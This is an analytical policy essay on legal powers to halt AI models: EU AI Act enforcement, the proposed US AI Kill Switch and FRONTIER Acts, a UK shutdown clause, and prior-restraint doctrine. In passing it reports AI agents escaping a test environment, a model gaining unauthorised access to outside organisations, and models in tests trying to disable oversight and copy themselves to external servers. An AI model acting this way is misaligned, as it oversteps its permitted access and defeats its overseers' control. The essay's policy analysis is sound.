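The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the companies whose models it might withdraw. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That December, the US trade representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American firms, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The Commission says it applies its rules equally to companies from every country.

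It therefore has possible motives for both kinds of error. It might spare an American model to protect a trade deal, or withdraw one to help a European competitor. There is no public evidence that it has done either. However, the EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, and a member state cannot dismiss the commissioner it nominated.

Industry pressure has had some effect on the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the 2026 amendments delayed them. The companies also wanted relief from the general-purpose rules but did not get it. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,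 2026). Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, itself favours stricter rules.

The scientific panel provides some independence. Its members cannot work for AI companies, and they can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission. But the Commission chooses them for renewable two-year terms, and the AI Office can refuse to request information on their behalf. The panel's rules do not expressly require anyone to publish an alert or the reasons for closing it, so the public might never learn that most of the panel had warned about a model and the office had closed the alert.

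A staff shortage could also cause the AI Office to miss cases where it should halt a model. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended Act requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee extra money.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

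The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in Europe and had found the office very cooperative before then. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it should depend less on company blog posts.

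Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

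Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research before release, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or withdrawal for any general-purpose model, and the EU courts had not ruled on its powers to order either.

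## Bills that would create a power to shut AI down

The European Commission already has a statutory power to withdraw a model but has not used it. In the United States and Britain, legislators have only proposed such powers. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use. By mid-September, senators had their own proposals, including a kill switch bill from John Kennedy, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

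Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will probably have to start again, and are likely to reuse much of the wording. Obernolte and Trahan took the core of their bill from a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The president can dismiss all of these officials.

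The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Events during structured testing don't count. In the text that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July, a covered incident is any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
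- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on unintended conduct requires harm. A coding agent that deletes files it was told to keep has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so an aggressive secretary could find a covered incident almost every week. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the company's main defence would be to argue that it is disproportionate.

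In another respect the trigger is narrow, because a dangerous capability does not count as an incident. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill deals with the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic. The bill fits the attack better, although OpenAI might argue that its agents' escape was still part of a structured test. The public evidence against Fable came from Amazon's researchers, whose work probably was structured testing. Officials would have needed evidence of an incident outside such testing.

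Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute backed the bill partly because models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. But under the same exclusion, the secretary could not order a shutdown based on those tests and would have to wait until a model did something similar outside a controlled test.

The bill covers companies that sell access to a model and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A well-funded laboratory with no product would be exempt at first, however capable its models. But the secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so the department would have a large say in which companies it could shut down.

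A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum penalty is about fifteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but about a quarter of the daily revenue of a developer that takes in $30 billion a year, so a large company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

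The appeal works like this:

| Time after the order | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell users |
| Within 48 hours | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within 7 days | The secretary must answer within five days of the request; silence counts as a refusal |
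| Within 60 days | The company can petition the D.C. Circuit |
| No deadline | The court rules |
| No deadline | The secretary reports to Congress on the order |
| No expiry date | The order ends |

The secretary cannot stall the case by staying silent, because the bill counts silence as a refusal. But a company refused this way may never learn why it lost, since the bill does not require the secretary to give it written reasons at any stage.

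The company could go to court without waiting for the secretary. The bill also doesn't exempt these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judges could presumably ask whether the secretary had a reasoned basis. Developers have no such protection under the 2018 export-control law. The weakness is speed, since nothing in the bill would make the D.C. Circuit move faster than it did in Anthropic's Pentagon case, which took 200 days.

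The order has no expiry date, so the secretary would never have to justify keeping it in force. The bill creates no dedicated inspector, and although the department's inspector general could investigate, the secretary could block some inquiries. The company must preserve the weights, which would keep the evidence intact for an investigator. It must also tell its users about the order, so the government could hardly keep the order secret.

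The secretary would have no express power to stop a training run or seize hardware. The bill lists measures only as examples, so a government lawyer might argue that a proportionate order could include either. That argument would be difficult to make because all the examples concern running a finished model or letting people use it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has a much more detailed emergency section. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This would cover companies with no revenue and training runs, both of which the Kill Switch Act leaves out.

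The secretary can act before any incident occurs, but must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also pose that risk by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

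Anthropic's main argument in June was that other public models gave the same help as Fable. That argument would have had some support in this definition, which requires that the help be "not publicly available". But the bill's specific exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model. A lawyer could argue either way about help available only from several competing chatbots.

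The secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination. Before issuing one, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The appeal is still internal, because the secretary may choose the hearing officer. But the secretary must prove that adequate evidence supports the order and show the developer "all information" behind it. The hearing clause makes no exception for classified material. Such full disclosure is generous to the developer, but may be impractical if the evidence came from an informant.

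A final order needs a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts and can be challenged in court by the developer. Every order must state what would end it. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the secretary has 14 days to answer. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate without these conditions or a deadline.

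The most serious gap is that no judge may suspend or review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. A wrongful halt could therefore last 45 days without judicial review, more than twice as long as the June controls. If the secretary then let the order lapse, no court could ever review it in the ordinary way. An official who wanted to hurt a company around a product launch could do so with a provisional order alone.

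The bill allows a constitutional claim at any time only if it challenges the section itself or the secretary's structure or authority. A developer claiming retaliation for its speech would be challenging the use of the power rather than its existence, so the government could argue that this claim also has to wait.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Congress would hear much sooner, because the secretary must send every order, including provisional ones, to four committees within three days, along with its basis and any technical assessment.

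Another clause makes this section the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is evidently meant to prevent a repeat of the June order. But the clause applies only when such a risk is the government's reason for acting. The letter to Anthropic cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could give the same reason and deny that catastrophic risk had much to do with it.

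According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), breaking an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private auditor, called an "independent verification organisation" in the bill. An auditor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. This is one of the few provisions in any of the bills that addresses failures to order a halt when one is needed. If the secretary ignored the warning, investigators would have a dated document from someone outside the agency. After the second 737 MAX crash, by contrast, the only record left by the FAA engineers who wanted to ground the plane was an unfinished analysis.

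These clauses may change. Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined her on the new version.

### A British clause aimed at data centres

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The clause would let ministers make regulations giving the government "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

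A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer network is compromised, that the use of an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could act without proof, but not on a worrying test result alone, because a network must already appear to be compromised.

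Within seven days of a shutdown direction, the minister would have to give Parliament a report explaining why it was given and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

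Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed it or might be about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. Read literally, this would let a minister close a data centre for skipping an emergency exercise, even if there was no emergency.

The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the measures and order compensation. But this right applies to the enforcement powers, and the clause does not expressly extend it to the original shutdown direction. An operator that resisted a mistaken direction could therefore ask for compensation, while one that obeyed immediately might have to rely on ordinary judicial review, where damages are rare. An AI developer renting space in the building has no express right to apply to the court.

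| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | British clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A minister |
| Ground | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk |
| Can it stop training? | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, by closing the data centre |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None |
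| Internal appeal | Answer within 7 days | Decision within 40 days | None specified |
| Access to a court | From the first day | Only after a final order | High Court for enforcement measures |
| Report to legislature | No deadline | 3 days | 7 days |

A company would get to court sooner under the Kill Switch Act, but the FRONTIER Act would do more to end an order that can no longer be justified. Congress could combine the two approaches.

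### Licences, resident evaluators and a ban

More ambitious bills appeared at the end of the year. A bipartisan group in the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and two weeks later, on 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared both with the updated FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

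The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. An agency with that power could keep a new model off the market without a halt order by not answering the developer's request. The checks on a halt order, such as expiry dates and written findings, do little to prevent this kind of delay. Developers need a deadline for the decision and a rule that allows release if the agency misses it. However, that rule would put pressure on an understaffed agency to refuse any model it had not finished testing.

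Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does without a statute. For example, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, Commerce's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research.

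Resident evaluators would narrow the information gap that helped Boeing, and unlike Boeing's delegates, they would work for the government. But after months in the same building as the company's engineers, they might come to see problems the same way. Rotating evaluators between companies would make this less likely and let them compare different developers' models.

The sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The timing undermines that promise, because the secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During those months, officials could stop a model without the evaluators and standards meant to guide that decision. Congress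 could reduce the risk by making early orders expire sooner.

According to a November 2026 report in the libertarian magazine Reason, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the government would not have to show an emergency under a ban, most disputes would be about whether a model had a forbidden trait, which would give much of the power to whoever ran the tests.

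### Keeping the regulator independent of the industry

The July FRONTIER text has fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules for the private auditors. To get a licence, an auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry. The regulator must require auditors to disclose their funding and to check their own staff for conflicts. An auditor loses its licence if something later compromises its independence. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the auditors were in practice.

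However, each developer would choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities similarly paid the credit-rating agencies that rated them. The bill does give auditors a reason to be strict, because an auditor can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected and it had not reported the weakness. But the bill also shields auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct, which removes another reason to be strict.

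Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no special rules on shareholdings or later jobs for the Commerce officials who would issue the orders. General federal law already forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. It also bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave, but does not stop them from immediately taking a job at an AI company. The president is exempt from the rule on financial interests, which leaves a gap if the president can dictate the secretary's decision.

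The commerce secretary would also appoint the bill's new under secretary for AI security, who would license the auditors, and the Senate would not vote on the appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, criticised the bill for doing little to set up the office that must carry it out.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, instead proposed a dedicated agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, in its model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The model law also included hardware monitoring, emergency powers, and permits for AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the group's summary in *RTFB*. A separate agency could develop its own experts and would not also have to promote exports. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, Congress probably could not stop the president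 from dismissing the agency's head.

### Would a halt order be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any punishment imposed after the speech. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

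The argument against a halt order is that taking a model offline prevents a great deal of speech before anyone has shown that it is unlawful. A chatbot produces text, its developer decides what kind of answers it should give, and millions of people use it to learn things. If courts accepted this argument, the government would need a very strong justification and could not ban more than necessary.

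Courts have been divided over whether software counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new decision. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech but said the order was aimed at what the program did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

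The *Corley* reasoning would help the government most when an order targets a model's actions. An order to stop an agent from breaking into hospital networks restricts speech no more than an order to stop a burglar does, but withdrawing a model because it explains how to culture a virus is much closer to censorship, although the danger may be greater. The speech claim is weakest against an order to stop a training run, since nobody is reading the model's output yet.

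Even if a court treated the bills as restricting speech, they could survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because it lacked procedural safeguards. The Court said that a censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before a ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. The Kill Switch Act would have trouble meeting that standard because the company has to sue and the court has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days without a judge, which would be hard to call brief. The MONITOR Act resembles film licensing most closely, so its drafters have the most reason to include fast court review.

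A developer could also bring a due-process claim because the Kill Switch Act does not require written reasons, especially after the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai* ruling on unclassified evidence. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer may also be too vague to support a penalty of $20 million a day. A claim for compensation would be harder to win, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building around a lake did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. The owner of chips would have a much better case if the government physically seized them.

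### Punishing opponents, acting too late and cutting off bystanders

According to Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the government has already tried to punish an AI company for what it said, so the fear that officials would abuse a shutdown power is plausible. Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His argument has some merit. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it, and a court can judge an official's conduct more easily against a statute than against an export rule applied beyond its original purpose.

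A secretary who disliked a company could probably find some unintended behaviour in its models that met the Kill Switch Act's definition, and the Act would not require the secretary to check whether competitors' models behaved the same way. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring such a check. If the secretary has published test methods, officials must normally apply them to the model before making a finding, which makes unequal treatment easier to expose. This requirement does not apply to provisional orders.

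Other critics could object that a shutdown would come too late. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time. If a model has copied itself to computers that the developer doesn't control, shutting down the developer's servers leaves the copies running.

Supporters answer that the bill would be most valuable for making companies prepare. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Under the bill, companies would have to build that ability before an emergency, and could use it themselves without waiting for an order. This is the strongest argument for the bill, and it would hold even if Congress dropped the emergency power.

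Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll does not show that voters want the homeland security secretary to control that capability.

A shutdown could also harm people who rely on the model. For example, a hospital that uses it to sort emergency calls might have no substitute ready. The Kill Switch Act calls for the department to consider such harm when it writes its general rules, and suggests slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version before shutting anything off. But the emergency clause requires only that an order be proportionate. The company must warn its users, but the warning could arrive with the outage, and the bill gives users no appeal of their own.
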